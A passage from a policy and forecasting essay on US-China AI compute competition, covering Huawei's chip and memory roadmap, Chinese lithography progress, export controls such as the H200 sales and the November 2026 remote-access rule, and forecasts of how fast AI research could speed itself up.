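Huawei's longer-term plan, LogicFolding, is to stack layers of processor circuits. By 2031 it hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process, two generations beyond TSMC's current best, while still printing each layer with DUV. Huawei plans to use folded circuits in several generations of phone chips before the first Ascend chip with them in 2030. Phone chips are easier to stack because they are small and run cool. At the defect rates in the yield example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, compared with fewer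 than 2% of stacks of full-size AI dies. But Chinese packaging companies have long experience, and export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond layers together. Nvidia plans to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028.

Huawei may do somewhat better than its published plans. Summarizing Epoch AI's study in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) noted that Huawei had presented a faster roadmap in September 2026, but they still thought it unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

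### What the chips do in practice

Satellite images help check these estimates. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI datacentres in China. They counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs, estimated how much heat these could remove, and used that to work out how much power the computers inside could use. They inferred which chips each building held from records of Ascend sales, allowing four months for delivery. Moving fans and water vapour showed which buildings were running.

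The estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's directory entry *Huawei Horinger* projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

The shortage goes well beyond Horinger, which is only one site and a poor measure of the whole country. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips elsewhere, but Huawei's entire output for 2026 would fill only about three-quarters of Colossus 2. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that in September Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home.

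Software, the last step in the chain, has improved faster, but Huawei's CANN is still much less mature than CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips. Programmers have also spent years adapting their work to CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia.

In December 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), the chips are 950DTs and already handle large-scale user traffic. By DeepSeek's figures, the model typically takes 277 milliseconds to produce the first word, then generates about 138 tokens (words or parts of words) a second.

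This is inference (running a finished model), so it does not show that DeepSeek can now train a frontier model on Ascend. It still matters for training, because running queries on Huawei's chips frees Nvidia chips for other work. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, go further than Epoch AI. They consider Huawei's software "already mature" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. If they are right, software will stop being a major obstacle well before memory does.

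### Chinese machines to make the chips

SMIC's capacity depends on imported equipment. China bought about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that the country uses ASML machines to make all its advanced chips. Fabs can get more use out of their existing machines with spare parts and independent engineers, but China would have to build its own to stop relying on foreign suppliers.

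DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, had delivered the first five Chinese-made immersion DUV machines to chip factories for testing. The company reportedly plans about 20 for 2027, while ASML installs about 130 a year. The Chinese machine prints 28 nm features in one exposure and is said to reach 7 nm with several, but nobody has published its speed or accuracy. Many of its parts still come from Japan, and delays there have limited production in 2026.

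EUV is further off. Reuters found that former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, using parts from older ASML machines. It fills most of a factory floor and produces EUV light, but had not yet made working chips. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. The team has struggled to match the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The light is also weaker. Tom's Hardware reports that one Chinese group has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, publicly confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing EUV.

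A working chip in 2030 would be a long way from mass production. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, but the technology did not produce commercial chips until 2019.

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which AI Futures Project wrote in June 2026 with the publication The Substrate, uses the history of lithography to estimate when Chinese machines will be in large-scale commercial use. One method takes the time the world's industry needed to go from starting work on a technology to using it commercially, and adds it to the date China started. For EUV that took 23 years, and China began seriously in 2015 or 2021, depending on the definition. The other method finds the ASML machine most like China's current one and adds the years ASML then needed to reach commercial use. The Shenzhen prototype looks like ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which were 12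 to 14 years away from commercial 5 nm production.

| Chinese machines in large-scale commercial use | Counting from the start of the effort | Matching today's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

These are starting points for a forecast, and they rest on one company's experience. Analysts at the bank UBS sound more optimistic about DUV. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that they expect China to produce DUV machines in volume within two to five years. The two forecasts differ partly because they predict different things. A company can build many immersion machines before a chipmaker can use them to print 7 nm chips reliably and cheaply. The forecasts agree on EUV, since UBS considers a Chinese machine unlikely within ten years.

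### Early 2030s or late 2030s

The AI Futures Project thinks China may make significant amounts of its own chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays weak, but perhaps not until the late 2030s if it becomes strict. China could meet the earlier date without its own EUV machines. With imported DUV machines, enough memory and tolerable yields, it could make a great many 7 nm chips by 2032, though each would be slower and use more power than an American one. China's plentiful electricity makes that less of a handicap than it would be elsewhere.

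In a discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a paper on Huawei's systems, someone writing for the *AI 2027* team gave China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in both compute and AI capabilities after 2030. One reason was that China might have mastered EUV lithography by then. The group's later lithography forecast puts that in the late 2030s, which weakens this reason. The other reason, that the United States would run short of power, still holds.

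Several things could bring the dates forward. Chinese engineers know which approach to EUV worked, and can skip ones that ASML tried and dropped. China has also hired people who built the original machines, and Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times. The state's main chip fund has about $48 billion to spend in its current phase and explicitly targets lithography, so suppliers can go ahead without a commercial case. TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts "Chinese ASML" by 2030* (2026) reported that a second Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, may also start 7 nm production. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have fully Chinese DUV machines by 2030, and EUV machines at a pre-commercial stage. "Pre-commercial" is a broad term, since by one reading ASML's EUV machines were at that stage for 13 years.

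AI might speed up the work by writing the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine or by simulating experiments. If AGI arrives late, chip engineers might get only modest help from AI for most of the decade. A slow takeoff that began in 2027 would instead give both countries years of strong AI assistance in their factories. The country with better models and more chips to run them would presumably gain more, at least at first.

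Other considerations suggest a later date. Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could get ASML's, and the domestic machines improve slowly without use in real factories. A single missing material can also hold up production, and Chinese suppliers provide less than 1% of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, even for older DUV processes. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, was similarly cautious about official optimism in October. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* predicts that China's shortage will worsen because its need for AI compute is growing exponentially.

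The evidence fits large-scale Chinese production of AI chips in the early to mid-2030s better than in 2028 or 2040. The late 2030s are more plausible if China fails to expand its production of memory chips, or if other countries stop selling and servicing chipmaking equipment.

### How long parity would take

A large supply could still be far smaller than the American one. A simple formula shows how long the rest of the way might take. Suppose a rival's yearly output is N times China's, and China's output grows by a yearly factor k times as large as the rival's. If the rival's output doubles each year while China's triples, k is 1.5. The ratio shrinks by a factor of k every year, so the two outputs are equal after:

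years to parity = ln N ÷ ln k

| Ratio at the start (N) | k = 2 | k = 1.5 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (Huawei and Nvidia in 2026) | 4.6 years | 7.9 years | 17.7 years |
| 100 (Chinese HBM only, in 2028) | 6.6 years | 11.4 years | 25.3 years |

The result depends much more on k than on N, the starting ratio. Quadrupling N adds two years when k is 2, while lowering k from 2 to 1.2 adds thirteen years even with the smaller N.

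Epoch AI's numbers allow a rough estimate of k. Nvidia's output grows from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to about 100 million in 2028, slightly more than doubling each year. In the optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei's output also roughly doubles each year, from 880,000 in 2026 to between 12 and 18 million in 2030. So if Nvidia kept up its pace until 2030, k would be close to 1, and Huawei's output would hardly have grown relative to Nvidia's in four years.

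Huawei spends the first half of that period replacing foreign memory with Chinese memory. In this optimistic case, growth after 2028 is much faster, at roughly 3.5 to 4.2 times a year. If its rival were still doubling, k would be between about 1.7 and 2, and the two companies' outputs would match between about 2035 and 2037 if both could keep this up. Neither seems likely to. Much of the growth at China's memory makers would come from converting ordinary production lines to HBM, which they can do only once. American growth might also slow for lack of money or power, and parity would then come sooner.

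Huawei and Nvidia are also only proxies for their countries. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI compute production, while Google and others add a good deal to Nvidia's output.

China could match the total computing power of America's yearly chip output with chips a quarter as fast by making four times as many, if it had enough memory, wafers and power. Its individual chips may catch up later or never, since Huawei's most ambitious plan would reach the density of a 1.4 nm process in 2031, about two years after TSMC expects to offer one, and with worse yield and power use.

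In a crisis, a country's installed chips matter more than the chips it made that year, and China's stock would catch up with America's later than its output would. Suppose American output has long grown by 50% a year and Chinese output by 125%, so that k is 1.5. Starting from a ratio of 25, the outputs match after 7.9 years. By then, China's stock of home-made chips is only half of America's, because more of the American chips date from earlier years. The stocks match about 1.7 years later. Imported chips would give China a head start, and scrapping old ones would shorten the lag, but neither would remove it if growth is this uneven.

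Pooling chips in one project, by contrast, would help China catch up sooner. With the shares that *AI 2027* gives each country's leading project, the Chinese project would match the American one once China's chip stock reached 30% to 40% of America's. In the worked example, that happens after about seven years, before the two countries' yearly chip outputs are equal and more than two years before their total stocks are.

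## What export controls can and cannot do over ten years

American export controls are one reason China may have to wait until the 2030s for enough chips. They cover several stages of the supply chain and affect AI at different speeds. Limits on finished chips reach AI systems within a year or two, while limits on chipmaking machines take about five years. A government should therefore care most about limits on chips if it expects AGI in 2028, and about limits on machines if it expects AGI in 2036.

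### How long each kind of control takes

A company that buys AI chips needs 6 to 12 months to obtain and install them, then another 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them. If a government blocks the sale, the effect on the company's models appears after roughly the same delay. Its customers may notice sooner, because newly installed chips can run existing models immediately.

Export controls on chipmaking machines take longer to affect AI than controls on chips, because they have to reduce chip output first. China has been unable to buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines since 2019, and the damage to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was apparent by about 2023. If a limit on machines that began in 2025 took as long to work, it would reduce chip output in the late 2020s and affect AI systems a year or two later.

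Stockpiles further delay the effects of export controls. Huawei is still using foreign memory that Chinese buyers stockpiled before the 2024 limits, and the DUV machines China has already imported will last much longer if it can get spare parts. A ban on new machines alone therefore does much less than one that also covers servicing.

| What the limit covers | What follows | Delay before AI systems suffer |
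|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | Companies look for other chips | Almost none for running models, 6–18 months for new ones |
| Finished chips | Companies install fewer chips and train smaller models | 1–2 years |
| Memory and chip-design software | Chipmakers use up their stocks, then finish fewer chips | Between 1 and 5 years |
| Chipmaking machines | Factories grow slowly and stay on older processes | About 5 years |

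Critics of chip policy argue that new factories and limits on chipmaking machines will take too long to matter if AGI is only a few years away. TSMC's first factory in Arizona, for example, took about five years from announcement to production. But if AGI comes after 2035, the critics argue, China will have had a decade to build its own chip industry and a strong reason to do it. They also expect chips to go to whoever pays the most, much as Russia still sells oil despite sanctions.

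Defenders of the controls reply that this leaves out the years in between. A limit that begins to work in 2027 or 2030 affects any crisis from then until the mid-2030s. Russian oil has sold at a discount of $15 to $20 a barrel, so sanctions can cost the target money even when they are partly evaded. Chips should be easier to control than oil, since a single company makes EUV machines and another makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Even if Chinese models were as good as American ones, a country with ten times the compute could run ten times as many copies.

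The critics' dilemma is a good argument against expecting subsidised American factories to decide a crisis in 2028, but a much weaker one against limits on finished chips, which work quickly enough to matter even then.

### The November 2026 rule at each stage

Until November 19, 2026, American law restricted the sale of advanced chips but not their rental, so a Chinese company could legally train a model on restricted chips in a Malaysian datacentre. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export control rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, changed this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any datacentre they know will provide a large amount of compute to Chinese companies. They also need a licence for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau thinks chips sent there are likely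 to be diverted. American-owned buyers are exempt if the supplier reports the sale.

The threshold is low. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", summed across linked datacentres. About 760 Nvidia H200 chips would reach it, far fewer than a company needs to train a frontier model.

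The rule will first affect Chinese companies' ability to run their models. Datacentres that already serve these companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or cut them off, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's findings. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

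The effect on new models comes later. If a company loses its rented chips in February 2027, the models it would have started training then would have appeared between August 2027 and August 2028. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may respond by training in China and running finished models abroad. That would make sense because a company can run a model at many small, unlinked sites that each stay below the threshold, while training usually needs one large cluster.

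Chip design is even slower. Foundries such as TSMC must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted datacentre chip unless there is evidence otherwise, and the rule leaves designers in China fewer ways to provide that evidence. A designer who loses access to a foreign foundry would have to adapt the chip for a Chinese foundry. New designs usually take one and a half to two years, so replacements might reach datacentres around 2029.

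The rule's main provisions do not restrict chipmaking machines, so the rule does not directly slow SMIC's expansion. It might even help SMIC, because companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips will want Huawei's. Huawei already cannot meet demand at home, so the extra customers will not raise its output next year. But they make it safer for Chinese companies to invest in memory plants and factories that will open around 2030.

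The rule would therefore weaken China most in a crisis between late 2027 and about 2030. In a crisis in early 2027, Chinese companies would still be using models they had trained on rented chips. By 2035 they would depend mainly on Chinese factories, which the rule may have helped to build.

### Two opposite effects of time

When the United States widened its export controls in October 2023, Rhodium Group's *All in* described the policy as a bet that time was on America's side. But China was speeding up its efforts to replace American technology, so time could help either country.

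A longer timeline helps China because export controls give Chinese suppliers customers. Chipmakers that cannot buy from ASML have to use domestic machines they would otherwise avoid, and those machines improve faster as a result. Chinese engineers also found ways around early controls quickly. The October 2022 rules were meant to keep Chinese chipmaking at 14 or 16 nm, but within a year SMIC had made a 7 nm processor for a Huawei phone. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes this as part of a pattern. Regulators also failed to anticipate that companies could use large numbers of weaker chips, or that manufacturers could sell chips with connection speeds that the buyer could change later.

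Anthropic sees little evidence that Chinese substitutes will threaten the American lead. Its *2028* paper notes that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its main chip fund years before the controls. This shows that China would have wanted its own chip industry anyway. But the controls could have sped up that industry's development, since subsidies alone had not persuaded China's chipmakers to give up foreign machines.

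Time also helps the United States, because the effects of equipment controls compound. SMIC's substitute for EUV, exposing each layer several times, becomes slower and less reliable as circuits get finer, and it probably stops working around 2 nm or 1.4 nm even if SMIC executes it perfectly. Engineers also learn to build the next generation of machines by using the current one in factories, so a country missing one generation starts late on the next. SMEE, a Chinese lithography company founded in 2002, still had almost no market share in 2025.

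The parity formula's starting ratio N and relative growth factor k also show how these effects depend on the date. After t years:

ratio of the rival's supply to China's = N ÷ kᵗ

If the ratio starts at 25 and k is 1.4, a limit on chip sales that halves China's supply at once would double the ratio to 50. If Chinese industry responded by growing faster, k might rise to 1.5. A limit on chipmaking machines would not change the starting ratio but might lower k to 1.3 from the fifth year.

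| Policy | Ratio after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new limit | 13 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Limit on chips, no Chinese response | 26 | 9.3 | 1.7 |
| Limit on chips, faster Chinese growth | 22 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Limit on machines | 13 | 5.0 | 1.3 |

In the third row, the limit on chips gives the United States a large advantage after two years and none after ten. The limit on machines has no effect at first, but after ten years China is still behind when it would otherwise have been ahead. These growth rates are illustrative, and generous to China before 2030. The lasting effect of the chip limit depends on whether k is 1.4 or 1.5, and nobody could confidently predict which.

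### The H200 episode

In December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 is much slower than Nvidia's newest products but faster than anything Huawei makes. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts".

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January 2026. The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse sales of these chips to China, but it now agreed to consider each application for chips below set limits on speed and memory bandwidth. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number sold to customers in the United States, and could not delay any American order. An independent American laboratory had to test samples, and buyers had to screen anyone who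 used the chips remotely. The government also wanted 25% of the revenue from the sales. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect its share as a tariff.

By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, reportedly including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but no chips had been delivered, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that he had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, so he does not seem to have been the obstacle by then.

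Beijing was also restricting the chips. In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, although Washington had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each. Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep the chips outside the mainland so that domestic chipmakers could grow. The regulators suggested Hong Kong, which has its own customs system but is treated as part of China under American export law.

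Nvidia gave up selling US-approved AI chips to China in November. Jensen Huang, its chief executive and the main advocate of selling to China, resigned, and five days later his interim successor, Colette Kress, said that shipments had stopped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts these sales at $2.4 billion. Nvidia's datacentre revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter alone. Its forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from datacentre chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

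Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) shows that Washington had not withdrawn its permission, so at the start of December 2026 a company could still apply to sell H200s to China, but Nvidia was not selling any. The presumption of refusal still applied to faster chips, and the new rule covered rentals. The policy may become stricter, since Democrats take control of Congress in January and are already investigating the sales and the licences, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*.

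### Whether sales keep China dependent

Huang argued that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. The strategic argument is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them. Huawei would then have fewer customers, less money for research and less feedback on its products. Opponents reply that the sales would strengthen Chinese AI without slowing the Chinese chip industry.

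Chinese developers do depend on Nvidia's software, as DeepSeek found when it tried to train R2 on Huawei's chips. But chip sales can prolong this dependence only if Beijing lets imported chips take customers from domestic suppliers, and in 2026 it refused. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market by the time the H200s arrived.

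Huawei was also selling every chip it could make. While that remains true, imported H200s add to China's supply of compute rather than replacing Huawei chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* likewise argued that the sales would give China high-end chips it could not otherwise get, and so lead to better Chinese frontier models. If all ten companies had received allowances of 100,000 chips each, they could have bought a million H200s. These have about the same computing speed as a million H100s, while Huawei's entire output for 2026 equals about 880,000 H100s.

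Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. Chinese companies want the chips, so their executives have a reason to say this.

The evidence favours the opponents of chip sales to China, though H200 sales were too small to show what large-scale imports would do. If China comes to depend on American chips at all, it will probably take years of unrestricted trade. That dependence would therefore matter little in a crisis in 2028, and by 2035 Beijing would have had many chances to end it.

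### What gets past limits on chips

Smuggling may have brought China more compute than the licensed sales did. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. SemiAnalysis found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached the country. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that would be enough power for roughly a million H100s. This conversion is imprecise because newer chips do more work per watt, but if it is about right, China has obtained more compute from restricted chips than Huawei will produce in 2026.

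Weak enforcement helps smugglers. In July a Republican congressman, Bill Huizenga, attacked the bureau for guidance that seemed to let Chinese companies keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips even if they had got them through smuggling or a loophole. Kessler answered that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves.

Renting chips was easier than smuggling them because it was legal. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not acted by May, and the bureau closed it by regulation instead. The new rule's effect will depend on enforcement. The bureau will consider licence applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or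 videos, so inspectors may have to find out which models a ByteDance datacentre is actually running.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, hardly depends on chip sales. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Anthropic notes in its paper that a laboratory still needs a certain amount of compute to distil effectively, so limits on chips hinder distillation without stopping it. Because distillation requires a better model to copy, it is more useful for staying a few months behind than for overtaking. An American company could prevent competitors from distilling its best model by keeping it private, but it would give up the revenue from selling access to it.

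The later AGI arrives, the less these leaks matter to the balance of compute. A million smuggled H100s are a large part of China's supply in 2026, but in Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei alone would produce 12 to 18 times that amount in 2030. Distillation does not lose importance in the same way, since American companies may still be selling access to their models in 2035.

### Stricter enforcement or looser controls

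Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 differ mainly in whether the United States stops these leaks. In the first scenario, it stops them and also restricts the servicing of chipmaking machines. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't get the capabilities that American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, China uses American chips at home, which frees older chips for the datacentres that Huawei and Alibaba build abroad.

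The paper supports the first scenario by estimating that stricter limits would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It does not show how a compute advantage of that size becomes a lead of 12 to 24 months. In *AI 2027*, a five-to-one advantage produced a lead of only a few months because China pooled its chips. Anthropic's figure is more a goal than a forecast, though it is plausible if China does not pool its chips and can no longer distil American models.

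Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argued in February for looser controls. On this view, a blockade makes sense if a few years' delay would let American companies reach superintelligence first and gain a permanent advantage. Otherwise, it shuts American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and leaves it to Chinese competitors. According to the commentary, progress from scaling had stalled and the leading models had become hard to tell apart. It also pointed to GLM-5, a Chinese model with strong coding skills built entirely on domestic chips.

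Progress in 2026 has made the premise of a plateau outdated. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs than they had in all of 2025, and METR later studied Anthropic and found that progress was speeding up. The argument about what would follow from a plateau is still worth considering, because forecasters continue to give some probability to AGI arriving in the 2030s or later.

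The argument has some force for finished chips. A chip sold in 2026 would be nine years old in 2035. If world output doubled every year, all the chips made in 2026 would equal about 0.2% of 2035 production. The sale would still have indirect effects, because Chinese companies could use the chips to train better models, win customers and perhaps design better hardware. But it would not decide who had more compute in a crisis that late.

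The argument does not extend to chipmaking machines, which matter more the later AGI comes. The commentary was responding to Sullivan and his co-author Tal Feldman, who wanted to tighten controls on every layer of the supply chain if superintelligence was near. Their advice on machines suits a later date better, because a control that takes five years to work would do little about a crisis two years away.

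A slow takeoff is also a problem for the Brookings argument, which ties policy to when superintelligence arrives. If AI took over AI research in 2027 but superintelligence was still years away, the number of chips each country had would limit how much automated research it could do. Loosening controls because superintelligence was far away would then give China more compute when compute was most useful.

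No government knows which of these situations it is in. Washington can tighten a rule later, but it cannot recall chips that Chinese companies have already installed, which favours caution about sales. But strict controls can also have permanent effects, because developers who have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia when sales resume.

Limits on machines have the opposite political problem, because they must survive for years before they have much effect, and American policy has rarely been that stable. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025. The Trump administration abandoned it in May, approved H200 sales in December, and tightened the rules again eleven months later. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security had been speeding up H200 approvals, but the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote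 Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the latest rule.

Trade negotiations can weaken the same limits. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off on adding more than 100 companies to its list of restricted buyers, to avoid provoking Beijing. One of them was CXMT, China's main memory maker, whose output largely determines how many AI chips Huawei can finish. If CXMT had been listed, American companies would have needed a licence to send it any goods or technology, and the department would probably have refused. Leaving CXMT off the list may matter more in a crisis in the 2030s than selling H200s to China.

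## How takeoff speed changes the value of a lead

Chips and export controls help determine which country leads in AI and by how many months. The value of that lead depends on how fast AI is improving at the time.

### How AI research could speed itself up

In AI research, AI has taken over more of the work of writing code and running experiments than of choosing experiments and interpreting the results, because a company can easily check whether code passes its tests but not whether a research idea was good.

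An AI that could do both kinds of work as well as the best humans would remove the shortage of researchers. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a nonprofit research group, estimates that the people behind today's biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits". A company could run thousands or millions of copies of such an AI. The copies would improve the software they run on, which would make them better researchers and bring the next improvement sooner. Progress that accelerates this way without additional chips is called a software intelligence explosion.

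Ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Progress accelerates only if the AIs doing the research improve faster than the problems get harder. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examined how much past research effort had improved algorithms and concluded that the feedback could be strong enough for progress to accelerate.

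*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind *AI 2027*, estimates how long humans would need for each step towards superintelligence without help from AI and with a fixed supply of chips. It then estimates how much AI would speed up the work.

| Step | Time for humans alone (median) | Speed-up from AI during the step |
|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times |
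| From there to an AI vastly better than any human at AI research | 19 years | 25 to 250 times |
| From there to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times |

The 19 years of human work in the middle step would take about nine months at a constant 25-fold speed-up, and about one month at 250-fold. Because the speed-up grows during the step, the forecast was four months. In total, more than a century of human research fits into about a year. The forecast is very uncertain. The 80% range for the last step runs from 2.4 to a million years of human work, and the two men later added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuition.

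### What limits the speed

Experiments take time and chips, however fast the programmers are. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that superhuman coders would make the programming about 100 times faster, but expected research as a whole to go only five times faster. The general rule is:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time unaffected + share affected ÷ speed-up of that share)

If programming took half of a project's time, making programming 100 times faster would make the whole project just under twice as fast, since the other half would take as long as before. A laboratory would also have to reorganise its work to reach a fivefold speed-up, for instance by changing how projects share chips. Going much further would require AI to get better at choosing experiments, a skill forecasters call research taste.

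Training is another delay, because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit fully from better algorithms. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025) put a typical training run for a leading model at about three months. Its simplest model of an intelligence explosion without this delay is equivalent to:

months until software reaches its limit ≈ T × N ÷ ln 2

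T is the number of months the next doubling of software efficiency would take. N is the number of doublings needed before progress becomes twice as fast, so a low N means strong feedback. Forethought roughly estimated N at 5, with a plausible range from 2 to more than 10. To double the overall pace, a company must also halve its training time, which it can do by using one doubling of efficiency to train equally good models faster. That raises N from 5 to 6, so the explosion takes 20% longer. The delay is proportionally larger when feedback is very strong, since raising N from 1 to 2 doubles the time.

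This calculation assumes that training runs get shorter gradually, as AI takes over more of the research. Forethought also modelled a case in which full automation comes suddenly, while training runs are still long and algorithms are improving about ten times faster than today.

| N | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
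| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Forethought concluded that an intelligence explosion in less than ten months was unlikely, unless companies had already shortened their training runs or could greatly improve their models without retraining them. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives only four months after the superhuman AI researcher. The two figures are not quite comparable, because superintelligence might arrive well before software reaches its limit, but the scenario is clearly at the fast end.

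*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson, 2025) distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own development, through better software, better chip designs and greater chip production. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, but a better chip has to be manufactured first. If the software feedback is too weak to produce superintelligence on its own, progress will depend on making more chips, and the takeoff will last years.

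One objection to a fast takeoff is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing each job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought has examined this objection and doubts that a data shortage would stop progress from accelerating.

### How the forecasters changed their takeoff model

In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Its replacement, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), was much less aggressive. In the median case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last if only research taste improved. Most of the change came from a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, based on how fast AI had moved from ordinary to expert human performance in other areas.

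If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings, which make research about a thousand times faster, would take ten months at a ratio of 0.7 and six and a half years at 1.2. The full model gives shorter times because it also includes growth in the number of chips and further gains in coding. Its results are also very uncertain. In 38% of simulations the doublings still got faster, and in 17% the feedback was at least as strong as in the old model.

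In August 2026 the forecasters began accounting for the time needed to train new models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in their forecast. They had previously treated software improvements as taking effect without that delay.

Lifland still expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, mainly because the model omits AI's help with chips and the wider economy. In December he raised his estimate of the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. He told AXRP that his median was two years but his 80th percentile was about ten.

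For the period from an Automated Coder to AGI, Halstead gave each simulation a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal chances. He did this to account for AI's help with chips, which he thinks makes takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. He also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months, because real research has more steps that must happen in sequence than any model includes.

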